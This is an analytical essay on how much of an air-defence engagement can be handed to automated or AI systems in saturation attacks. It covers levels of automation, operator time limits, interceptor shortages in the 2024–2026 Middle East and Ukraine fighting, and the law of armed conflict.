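# Delegating targeting and engagement decisions to AI in saturation attacks and high-intensity combat

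## The steps of an engagement and the levels of automation

Armed forces have let machines take part in the decision to fire for decades, mostly in air defence, where missiles can arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to deal with them one at a time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries operate air-defence systems. Once a crew has switched them on, some of these systems can run a whole engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against one target, from detecting it to checking the result. The question of how much of an engagement to hand to a machine also arises in the rest of high-intensity combat, which is sustained fighting between well-armed forces with heavy losses and little time for decisions.

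Suppose a warship detects twelve anti-ship missiles flying low over the water from two directions. An airliner that has just left a coastal airport is climbing on one of the same bearings. The ship carries interceptor missiles, and a rapid-fire gun for whatever gets past them. Twelve missiles may be more than these weapons can handle at once, which would make this a saturation attack. The commander holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit an engagement, and has a minute or two to use it. She can approve every shot herself, or she can switch the system to a mode (a selectable setting) in which it fires by itself within operating limits on area, time, target type and number of shots. If she approves every shot, she may not get to all the missiles in time, and some will become leakers, the ones that get through the defence. Letting the system fire by itself risks a wrong engagement,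 one that hits a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected object or person, in this case the airliner.

The machine has done much of the work of an engagement before the operator chooses, and that choice covers only part of the rest.

### From detection to the check of the result

Detection is almost entirely automated. Software compares each radar echo with the background and reports those above a threshold. People choose where the radar searches and how sensitive it is. A lower threshold detects small, low-flying missiles earlier but also picks up more birds and wave crests.

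To track a target, software combines successive echoes into one record with a position, course, speed and height, and predicts where the object will be next. Operators intervene when tracks cross or merge, or when two objects swap track numbers, which is more likely when a dozen missiles fly close together.

Identification is harder to divide between software and crew. The software sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer (the "identification, friend or foe" system), and compares the track's speed, height and path with stored profiles and published air routes. The crew may know things that the ship's sensors can't detect, such as that a flight left late, that a friendly helicopter is returning with a broken transponder, or that intelligence officers expected an attack that morning. An object flying a few metres above the sea at close to the speed of sound is almost certainly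 a missile, but a climbing aircraft that gives no coded reply is harder to identify.

The system then estimates when and where each hostile track will arrive and ranks the tracks by the time left and the value of what the missile would hit. People set those values beforehand, for instance by ranking a troop carrier above its escort, and an operator can move a track up or down the list.

People are bad at calculating which weapon to assign to each target under pressure. If one interceptor destroys its target with probability p, and the shots are independent, then a target survives n shots with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 0.7. Firing one interceptor at each of the twelve missiles lets 3.6 through on average, while firing two at each lets through about 1.1 but uses 24 interceptors. With only 18 on board, the software must pick six missiles to receive a second shot, and an average of 2.3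 get through. Real systems solve a larger version of this problem, with several weapons, a different p for every pairing of weapon and target, and a value for whatever each missile threatens. Officers can forbid a pairing or hold some interceptors in reserve. But the software does not recheck the earlier labels, so if the airliner is labeled "hostile", the software will allot it an interceptor like any other track.

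Authorisation is the step in which someone with engagement authority permits the shot, for one target or for a group. It needs no calculation. The person can also give permission in advance by choosing a mode in which the system fires without further approval, and a machine "authorises" an engagement only in this sense.

Firing has long been divided between people and machines. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War corrected for the distance an aircraft would travel before the shells arrived, while the gunner tracked the aircraft by hand and decided when to shoot. On a modern ship, the computer times the launch and steers the interceptor. An officer may press the firing key, and on some weapons can still abort the shot in flight.

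The last step is to check the result. The radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still flying, and the software may propose another shot. A person can compare the radar picture with other reports, and may be the first to notice that the object shot down was not a missile. The same sensor can both find the target and check the result. The radar of the US Army's THAAD missile-defence battery, for example, searches for targets, tracks them, distinguishes warheads from other objects and assesses whether an intercept succeeded.

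### Two ways of measuring automation

The level of automation is how much of a given step the machine does without a person's decision. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The levels appear below in paraphrase, with the warship's decision to fire as the example.

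| Level | What the computer does | On the warship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer picks the target and the weapon unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every pairing of weapon and missile |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one recommended shot |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The system fires when the officer presses a key |
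| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system fires after ten seconds unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The system fires and reports the shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer must call up the record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The system reports some shots and omits others |
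| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The crew gets no report and has no means of stopping the shot |

The largest change for the commander lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system fires only if an officer approves. At level 6 the machine announces an engagement and carries it out unless a supervisor stops it within the time allowed, called the veto window. A crew with too much to do will therefore let incoming weapons through at level 5 and permit shots it should have stopped at level 6.

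Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They use separate levels because a single number cannot describe an engagement in which the machine tracks every object unaided and then waits for a key press. Detection and tracking are acquisition, identification and ranking are analysis, weapon assignment and authorisation are decisions, and firing is the action. Checking the result starts a new round of acquisition. The model is a tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes what the remaining people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

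*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that more automation need not mean less human control. The paper puts the two on separate axes and recommends high levels of both. It also faults the four-function model for keeping full automation as its implied goal. That seems unfair, since the model's stated purpose is to work out how much automation each function should have. The two-axis idea is sound for the engagement as a whole, since automatic tracking and ranking may give the commander the ten seconds she needs to look at the airliner. Within a single decision, however, the trade-off remains, because a system that must wait for her approval is not free to fire. Bode and Watts also give a reason to doubt that high automation and high control are easy to combine. In the air-defence systems they studied, each further delegation moved the crew from active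 control towards passive supervision.

### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Public debate mostly uses three labels: human in the loop, where a person approves each engagement; human on the loop, where a person supervises and can stop an engagement; and human out of the loop, where a person does neither. These labels describe only authorisation, not the other steps of an engagement.

On one hypothetical ship, software identifies each track at level 7, ranks the threats, recommends a shot and waits for approval at level 5. On another, officers identify every track themselves from radar, radio and flight schedules. Once they mark a track as hostile, the system assigns a weapon and fires at level 6, after a ten-second veto window. By the usual labels, the first ship has a human in the loop and the second only a human on the loop. Yet if the first ship's software has marked an airliner as hostile,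 the approving officer sees a hostile symbol, a countdown and little that would give her reason to refuse. The airliner may well be safer near the second ship, despite its weaker label, because a person there has already judged what the aircraft is.

Specialists apply the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They use "in the loop" for the two levels with the most human control, where a person deliberates about specific targets or chooses from a list. They use "on the loop" when a program picks the target and a person must approve the attack, because the person only reacts to the program's choice. Many other writers would call that arrangement "in the loop".

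They also argue that approval and veto can become the same in practice at machine speed, because the officer who formally approves each shot has so little time that she can only object or let it pass. This is convincing as a description of how much thought goes into the decision. But the system still fires under veto and not under approval when she does nothing, which will happen for some tracks in a saturation attack. A useful description of a setting therefore gives the level of automation for each step, the time a person has to act, and what happens if that person does nothing. Some systems let a crew change the levels during use, a design known as adjustable autonomy, so the description is accurate only until the next change.

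### Written rules and learned models

Much of the automation in air defence is older than present-day machine learning. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, entered American service at the end of the 1970s. In rule-based automation, engineers write the conditions themselves, such as treating a track as a missile if it is above a set speed, below a set altitude and closing on the ship. In machine learning, they supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit them. An investigator can read written rules to find the condition that led to a shot. This isn't possible with a learned model, so people must judge it mainly by testing, with the risk that it fails on inputs unlike its examples. Written rules can also fail in cases the engineers did not anticipate.

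This distinction is independent of the one between "automated" and "autonomous". For Bode and Watts, an automated function runs through a fixed sequence, while an autonomous function selects among courses of action based on sensor data. Even a simple device such as a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense. Hand-written code can also be autonomous. In 2021, Bode and Watts listed machine learning in the command module of an air-defence system as a possible future development.

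Tracking, ranking, weapon assignment and launch timing in an engagement have traditionally relied on written rules and equations of motion, while learned models have been used mainly for identification. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and others that sift radar signals and intercepted calls. They also report the use of learned models in the final approach to a target. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In a test by the German firm Helsing, a learned system had full control of a Gripen fighter in air combat against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise. Learned models may have taken over more of the engagement than outsiders can see, because militaries classify much of the detail, and Wood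 and colleagues had to infer some uses.

A buyer may learn little from a maker's training figure. The South Korean firm Hanwha advertises an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting model was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. That is about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or 3.7 hours at 60. The comparison is rough, because well-chosen stills can hold far more variety than continuous film. The number of different vehicles, seasons and kinds of damage in the set would matter more to a commander than either figure.

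### Weapons, advisers and targets

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, but a person gives the order to engage. A system's sophistication does not determine which category it belongs to. Israel's Harpy, which homes on radar emissions, is an autonomous weapon, and Wood and colleagues list it among weapons that made their own final selection of targets before the current wave of AI. Israel's Lavender uses phone records, social-media links and changes of residence to give people a risk score, but it is decision support because a person gives the order. Gospel, which does similar work for buildings and tunnels, is also decision support. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action that follows from Gospel's output.

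Some governments have defined "autonomous" much more narrowly. British doctrine in 2011 and 2017 reserved the word for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which hardly any existing weapon could do. A House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with those of other states. Under the ordinary definition, a system's classification can depend on its operating mode. The warship's system is decision support for the act of firing while it waits for the commander's key press, and an autonomous weapon once she selects the mode in which it fires without one.

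Wood and colleagues worry that people using decision support will defer to a ranked list rather than use their own judgement. Their concerns about weapons of narrow autonomy are mostly reliability and mistaken targets. This division is too simple for air defence, where a crew may rely on the machine's label as heavily as an analyst relies on a score.

A weapon's target matters as much as who gives the order. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, treats systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as less troubling because they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and can be overridden by humans. The missiles that the Phalanx destroys carry no people, whereas a strike on a building or a person is meant to kill or puts people nearby at risk.

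But equipment used to defend against munitions can often shoot at other targets. Air-defence systems also engage crewed aircraft, some ship guns can engage small boats, and the maker of the Russian AK-630M-2 advertises its use against troops on shore. Bode and Watts examined cases in which air-defence systems shot down three airliners and friendly military aircraft. Those were attacks on people, whatever the crews believed. So the Campaign can take comfort from a system's target being a munition only if the target is correctly identified. That is easier for a low, fast object closing on a warship, which has few innocent explanations, than for a man whose frequent changes of address could have many ordinary causes.

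## Working out whether people can keep up with an attack

Whether a crew has time to tell an airliner from a missile depends first on how far away its radar can detect a low-flying target. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, and the sea curves away beneath them. If the antenna stands h₁ metres above the water and the target flies at h₂ metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

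With the warship's antenna at 20 m and the missiles at 5 m, the radar horizon is 27.6 km away. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One at 900 m/s takes 31 seconds, and a propeller drone at 50 m/s takes 552 seconds.

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer takes 8 seconds to look at a track, check its label and approve the recommended shot. She could then approve shots at 11 of the slower missiles, 3 of the faster ones or 69 drones before the first of them arrived.

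The weapon system needs some of that time to form a track and launch an interceptor, which must meet the missile far enough out to keep debris off the ship. Suppose that tracking and launch take 12 seconds together, that the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that it must meet the missile at least 2 km from the ship. A missile at 300 m/s reaches the 2 km point after 85 seconds. The interceptor takes about 3 seconds to get there, so subtracting that and the 12 seconds leaves the officer about 70 seconds for decisions.

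| Target | Time from horizon to ship | Approvals in that time | Time left after weapon reaction and flight | Approvals in the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 50 m/s | 552 s | 69 | 497 s | 62 |
| Missile, 300 m/s | 92 s | 11 | 70 s | 8 |
| Missile, 900 m/s | 31 s | 3 | 13 s | 1 |

If the twelve missiles attacking the commander fly at 300 m/s and appear together, she has time to engage eight of them. With 18 interceptors she can fire two at each of the eight, and at the earlier hit probability of 0.7, an average of 0.7 of those eight missiles get through. Including the four she didn't reach, an average of 4.7 get through, compared with 2.3 when the software assigns all 18 interceptors at once. To engage all twelve, she would have to spend less than 6 seconds on each.

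A doubtful track leaves her less time. If she spends 20 seconds working out what the climbing aircraft is, she has time for six missiles instead of eight. She loses no time if she identified it before the missiles appeared. She can save time by approving targets in groups, such as everything below 30 m on one bearing, with one key press instead of several, but the airliner is then safe only if the height reading is right.

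The horizon formula applies to low flyers. A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so distant radars and satellites can detect it minutes before it arrives, although it falls much faster than any missile in the table flies.

### When approvals fall behind

In a long raid targets keep arriving, so the crew has to process them as fast as they come. At 8 seconds each, one officer handles 7.5 tracks a minute. If ten a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 2.5 every minute. After a little more than three minutes, eight tracks are waiting. A new arrival then waits 64 seconds, and by the time she has approved it, the 70 seconds available have passed. From then on, about a quarter of the missiles get no approval. Taking the most urgent or most dangerous tracks first changes which missiles go unapproved but has little effect on the number.

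An operator can fall behind before the arrival rate reaches her limit, because targets bunch. For random arrivals and a fixed handling time t, queueing theory gives an average wait of t × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of her time in use. If each track takes eight seconds to handle, ρ is 0.8 at six tracks a minute and the average wait is 16 seconds. At seven a minute the wait is 56 seconds. An operator who seems comfortable at six a minute is therefore one extra missile a minute away from losing targets. The formula may underestimate the wait, since it assumes that targets bunch by chance, and an attacker can time weapons to arrive together.

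### Hughes's salvo model

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, offered a simple way to work out what happens past the limit. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, treated a missile exchange as a single pulse, unlike a gun battle in which both sides wear each other down. If A attacking ships each send α accurate missiles, and B defending ships can each stop z of them, the number of defenders put out of action is

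(αA − zB) / x

where x is a ship's staying power, the number of hits it takes to disable it. The loss is zero if the defence can stop more than arrive, and it cannot exceed B.

Take two ships that can each stop eight missiles and can each survive one hit but not two. Their joint capacity is 16.

| Missiles arriving | Leakers | Share stopped | Ships disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
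| 18 | 2 | 89% | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 80% | 2 |

With four more missiles to face, the defence goes from complete success to losing both ships, even though it still stops 80% of what arrives. A defence can therefore have a high interception rate and still lose the battle if the targets are few and fragile. The same rate is less likely to mean defeat for a large city or an electricity grid, which can absorb more hits.

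Hughes intended the model for exploratory analysis, mainly for comparing fleets of equal cost when nobody knows where they will fight. In the model, a defence stops every missile up to its capacity and none beyond it, which no real defence does. Later versions let some missiles through from every salvo and allow for decoys. By contrast, Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, says in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10% of drones get through, so launching twice as many means twice as many hits. A defence may follow Withington's rule while it has capacity to spare and Hughes's equation once it has none.

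A ship can stop only as many missiles (z in the equation) as its sensors can track, its officers can approve firing at, its launchers and guidance radars can handle, and its magazine has interceptors for. The smallest of these numbers is the limit. If a ship has eight interceptors left, an automatic mode cannot stop more than eight missiles, however fast it decides. The case for automating the decision to fire therefore depends on the officers' decision time being the limit.

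### What ran short in recent raids

Published national totals are a poor guide to the pressure on a crew, because people fall behind when many weapons reach the same place together, and the totals do not record that. Russia set a wartime record on 13–14 May 2026 with about 1,484 drones and missiles in a day, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*. That averages about one a minute across the whole of Ukraine, and a single officer who takes 8 seconds per approval could in principle approve seven engagements a minute.

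Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*. The April attack also included drones. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 km, so the defenders had hours to prepare for the drones.

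In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. Calcalist's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* reports those rates as claims by Israel's defence establishment. If they cover everything launched, about 77 missiles and ten drones got through. The missiles killed 28 people, according to The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*. The time calculation predicts this gap between missiles and drones, though drones are also easier to shoot down. The US Navy was worried about the supply of interceptors. Its acting chief, Admiral James Kilby, told senators that ships were firing them "at an alarming rate".

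**The Gulf and Israel, 2026.** The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, in a campaign Washington called Operation Epic Fury. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that Iran had responded with more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day. Some Gulf states claimed to stop 80 to 90% of the incoming drones and missiles, but nobody has independently verified this. The United States and its partners intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles over the whole campaign, according to Cooper's *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026). Cooper gives no total of launches for the same period, so his figures can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

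Interceptor stocks fell quickly. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) estimates that American and Gulf crews fired 943 Patriot missiles in the first 96 hours, about 18 months of production. Israel used more than half of its Arrow interceptors in the same period. These numbers come from open-source tracking and are approximate, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found the same pattern over a longer period. By its estimates, reported in TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*, the American Patriot stock fell from about 2,300 before the war to 1,030 at the ceasefire of 8 April, and to between 759 and 827 by 27 July. THAAD interceptors fell from 452 to about 250 by the ceasefire and then held steady.

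Sensors also ran short after Iran hit an early-warning radar in Qatar, a tactical radar in Bahrain and at least two of the radars that serve THAAD batteries. According to FPRI, poorer tracking lets more incoming weapons through undetected, and crews fire more interceptors at each target to compensate. Losing a radar therefore leaves crews with less time and ammunition.

Russia has begun to replace the propeller drones it sends against Ukraine with jet-powered ones. This is a rough test of whether speed alone defeats a defence. The Ukrainian air force published separate counts of the jet-powered drones for three nights in November 2026, reported in UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 164 drones* (2026), UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with missiles and more than 300 drones* and Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 87 of 113 Russian drones*. Subtracting the jet-powered drones from the totals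 gives the last column.

| Night before | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November | 88 of 112 (79%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| 17 November | 48 of 92 (52%) | 157 of 214 (73%) |
| 26 November | 52 of 76 (68%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

The fast drones got through more often every night. The counts are preliminary (on 17 November the air force was still checking 60 more drones) and don't show which step of the engagement failed. A drone at 100 m/s would still take 276 seconds to cross the 27.6 km, enough time for more than 30 approvals. The extra speed may have been a bigger problem for the gun crews and pursuing aircraft than for the people giving permission to fire.

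Against ballistic missiles the shortage is plain. Russia launched more than 400 drones and 110 missiles on the night of 20 November, 27 of the missiles ballistic. Ukraine shot down 79 cruise missiles but only three ballistic ones, according to Fakti.bg's *Particularly Vile Tactic*. Over September, October and November it stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports. Israel's 86% in 2025 is not a clean comparison, because a missile from Iran flies farther and gives more warning. But Ukraine's magazines were nearly empty. An official told The Washington Post that ten Patriot interceptors remained on 7 October, according to Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph*. The United States delivered about 12 a month in 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelensky put the need at 150.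 Even that would be less than one for each of the 190 ballistic missiles that Russia can launch in a month, by the figure in Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*

In another raid that autumn, crews ran out of missiles partway through. Russia aimed most of its 36 cruise missiles at one river crossing in the Cherkasy region, a saturation attack in the strict sense, and the defenders shot down 23. UA.News' *A shortage of missiles hampered the Ukrainian air defense forces* quotes Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, describing an operator who "spots a target and wants to shoot it down" but has nothing left to fire, even though the operator decided in time.

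Russia's own defences have a different problem, which is a shortage of radars and batteries in the right places. Moscow claimed 1,336 Ukrainian drones in a single night in November, though no outsider could check the number. At 150 km/h, a drone gives a crew over ten minutes to respond after it crosses the horizon, if a radar is in place to detect it. But these drones fly very low, and Withington points out that Russia's air defences were never meant to cover the whole country.

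The public record of these wars shows shortages of interceptors and sensors much more clearly than shortages of time to make decisions. This is weaker evidence against automation than it seems, because armed forces do not publish how long their crews took to approve each shot. And if a battery was already in an automatic mode, the record would not show whether its crew would have run out of time without it.

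### The argument from the attacker's speed

Military writers often argue for automation by describing combat as a race. The attacker uses software to launch and steer many weapons at once, so a defender who decides by hand will be too late and must automate as well. Grigoraș and Mușat apply this argument to drone defence in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*. They argue that operators of present systems, such as the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense system, must examine each radar track and activate a weapon against each hostile one, which overloads them and lets part of a swarm through unopposed. To win, the defender must complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the enemy.

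Grigoraș and Mușat propose a more limited remedy than their argument suggests. They think people should keep the authority to identify a track as hostile, with help from software, and the machine should then choose the weapon and fire. This resembles the second hypothetical ship described earlier, on which officers do the identifying. It reserves the 8 seconds for identification, where they matter most. But Grigoraș and Mușat give no measured engagement times, and when they claim that automatic weapon selection would be "completely free of human error", they ignore the people who write the rules and confirm the labels. They would also consider full autonomy when the risk of firing is minimal or the threat is severe. Severity alone is a doubtful justification, since a severe threat can arrive while an airliner is nearby.

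American commanders have made similar calls. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted systems that could identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor" or a non-explosive means such as jamming. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He argued that defenders needed more autonomy because Russia was making its drones more autonomous to get around existing defences. A year later Lieutenant General John Rafferty, in the same post, asked for data to move more easily between levels of secrecy so that crews could engage targets faster, a change that would not remove anyone from the engagement.

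A defender's time depends on how fast the weapons fly, how far away sensors detect them and how many arrive together, not on how fast the enemy made decisions. Comparing an attack to a race between decision-makers is therefore partly misleading. A drone that chooses its own route by machine learning still needs 552 seconds to fly 27.6 km at 50 m/s. Navies put automatic guns on their ships decades ago because missiles were fast, even though those missiles had little intelligence of their own. The idea of getting inside an opponent's decision cycle applies when each side keeps reacting to the other, but most missiles on their final run do not react to the crew.

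The attacker's automation matters when it changes one of those quantities. Software can bring weapons from several directions to one point at once, which is the worst case for the queue. It can keep a drone on course despite jamming, so the defender has to shoot down a drone that jamming could once have turned away. It can also let a weapon change course late, which spoils the planned shot and forces a new decision with less time left. In those cases Gainey's argument holds, and a commander can test it by putting the new numbers into the calculation. Two automated forces might also drive each other into a wider fight, but that is a separate worry.

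### Other ways of buying time

Gainey thought that more sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy. The horizon formula supports his point about sensors, since a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would detect the same sea-skimming missile at about 235 km. At 300 m/s the missile needs 13 minutes to cover that distance, which is enough time for more than 90 approvals. The ship may be unable to fire until the missile crosses the ship's horizon, but the commander can use the extra minutes to identify the airliner, rank the threats and approve shots in advance. But such aircraft are few, need fuel and crews, and must already be in the air when the attack comes.

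More layers of defence help because each layer leaves fewer targets for the next. If three layers each stop 70% of what reaches them, and they fail independently, 2.7% of the attackers get through. The layers will not fail independently if they share a radar that the enemy has destroyed or a track that someone has labelled wrongly.

Extra crews can approve engagements in parallel. A second officer with her own sector would raise the number of missiles handled from the commander's eight to sixteen, if the attack divides evenly between the sectors. If it doesn't, one officer falls behind while the other waits. To divide the work in the 2026 war, Central Command placed American air defenders in partners' Patriot units and set up a regional cell in Qatar, staffed mostly by partner countries, to pass on warnings and coordinate who fires at what. Cooper, defending his own programme before Congress,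 called the resulting network the main reason Iran's salvos did less damage than Tehran intended. FPRI's figures suggest that a fall in launches also helped, by easing the load on every part of the defence. Iran's daily drone launches fell by about 83% after the fifth day, and its missile launches by 90%. Park attributes the drop to strikes on launchers, stocks and factories, to a possible breakdown in Iranian command, and perhaps to a decision to save weapons.

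Cheaper interceptors help with the limited supply of missiles. The Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for missiles and met drones with helicopters, fighters and short-range weapons, and American forces had purpose-built drone interceptors such as the Coyote. According to the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*, Cooper told senators that the United States had "flipped the cost curve", but his example was American attack drones making Iran spend expensive weapons, which does not help an American crew under attack. He also said that jet-powered models with better sensors were replacing the $35,000 drone. Park concludes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there is no good substitute for Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, so smaller stocks may force commanders to take more risks with each interception.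 According to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the Army will need until the end of 2029 to finish replacing the THAAD interceptors it used.

Automation cannot add interceptors and can use them up sooner, but the time it saves can partly make up for a shortage. If the ship fires one interceptor at each of the twelve missiles, checks the results and fires again only at the survivors, it lets through no more missiles on average than by firing two at each from the start. It also uses an average of 15.6 interceptors instead of 24, and the commander has 18. If she approves targets one by one, the last approvals come too late for a second shot. With an automatic mode that fires the first twelve together, the ship could get the results while the missiles were still about 15 km away. Against missiles at 900 m/s, the results would arrive when the missiles were about 2 km from the ship, too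 late for a second shot even with no person involved.

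## Deciding which decisions may be left to a machine

A shortage of time gives the commander a reason to let the system fire by itself, but she also needs to know whether the law allows it. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what anyone may attack and how. Most of its written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the main rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

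The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". A commander who shoots down a missile therefore has the same duties as a pilot who bombs a bridge.

### The duties of an attacker

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature, and a hotel housing troops qualifies by its use for as long as they stay. Soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless may not be attacked, nor may civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object with a normal civilian purpose,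 such as an airliner, is civilian too.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing power.

The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. She must do what she can to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. She must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

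These duties are harder to meet with a weapon that picks its own target, because its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the law that protects them, addresses this problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It says the user must judge in advance every strike the system might make, over the whole area and time in which it is active, and allow for any change she could reasonably foresee. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last moment a person can make the assessment. It cites the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

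An assessment made at activation soon goes out of date. Suppose the ship's interceptors reach 20 km and an airliner flies at 150 m/s. Any airliner that starts within 20 + 0.15T kilometres of the ship can come into range within T seconds. If the mode stays on for two minutes, the commander must know about every aircraft within 38 km. For ten minutes the distance is 110 km, and the area she must check is more than eight times as large. For an hour it is 560 km, which is farther than the ship's own radar can detect an airliner.

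### A missile, an aircraft and a person

How much the commander can settle in advance depends on the target.

| Target | What she can judge before activation | What can change before the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Missile over open sea | That any missile attacking her is a military objective; which ships and aircraft are nearby | A ship or aircraft enters the area |
| Crewed aircraft near an air route | That an enemy fighter is a military objective; where the air routes run | Which aircraft is on the bearing; whether it replies, turns or declares an emergency |
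| Person on the ground | Whether enemy troops hold the area | Whether this person is a fighter, is still fighting, has surrendered or is wounded |

An anti-ship missile remains a military objective until it hits something or falls into the sea. It carries nobody and cannot surrender. The legality of firing on a track therefore depends on a factual question, whether it really is a missile.

Proportionality is also simple to judge over empty water, even though the military advantage of each shot varies. If the ship can survive one hit but not two, stopping a missile after the first hit may save the ship, while stopping one earlier may only avoid repairs. No setting chosen beforehand can account for this difference, but if the expected harm to civilians is close to zero, the shot is proportionate in both cases, and the commander can make one decision for all twelve missiles. A merchant ship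 under the line of fire would change that, because stray shells and wreckage could hit it.

**Crewed aircraft.** Fighter jets are on the ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature. Their legal status is about as stable as a missile's, and so is an airliner's. But radar measures an aircraft's speed, height and direction, not whether it is military. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One is triggered by the signature of a type of submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. The other is triggered by utility trucks that soldiers sometimes drive, but fleeing civilians might drive them too. A climbing aircraft that gives no coded reply is more like the truck, because it could be military or civilian. Even a military aircraft can be protected if it is serving as an air ambulance.

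The commander has time for precautions with the aircraft that she doesn't have with missiles. She can call it by radio, compare it with the flight schedule or wait to see whether it turns. If she approves every shot herself, spending 20 seconds on the aircraft leaves two missiles unengaged, by the earlier calculation. But if the system fires by itself at low, fast tracks and leaves everything else to her, checking the aircraft doesn't delay any shot at a missile. She could then hardly claim that the check wasn't feasible, so delegating the missiles strengthens her duty to make it. In the ICRC's view, a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from a precaution that another feasible method would have allowed.

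The duty to cancel also affects the choice of automation level. A mistaken attack can "become apparent" in time to be cancelled only if somebody is watching and has time to act. At level 6 on the ten-level scale, an officer with a ten-second veto window may notice that the targeted aircraft has answered the radio, whereas at level 7 she learns of the shot only after the system has fired.

A person's protection from attack depends on conduct and intent, and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he keeps his protection, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is taking part in the hostilities. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. It could also fail to distinguish a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. Even a white flag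 is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

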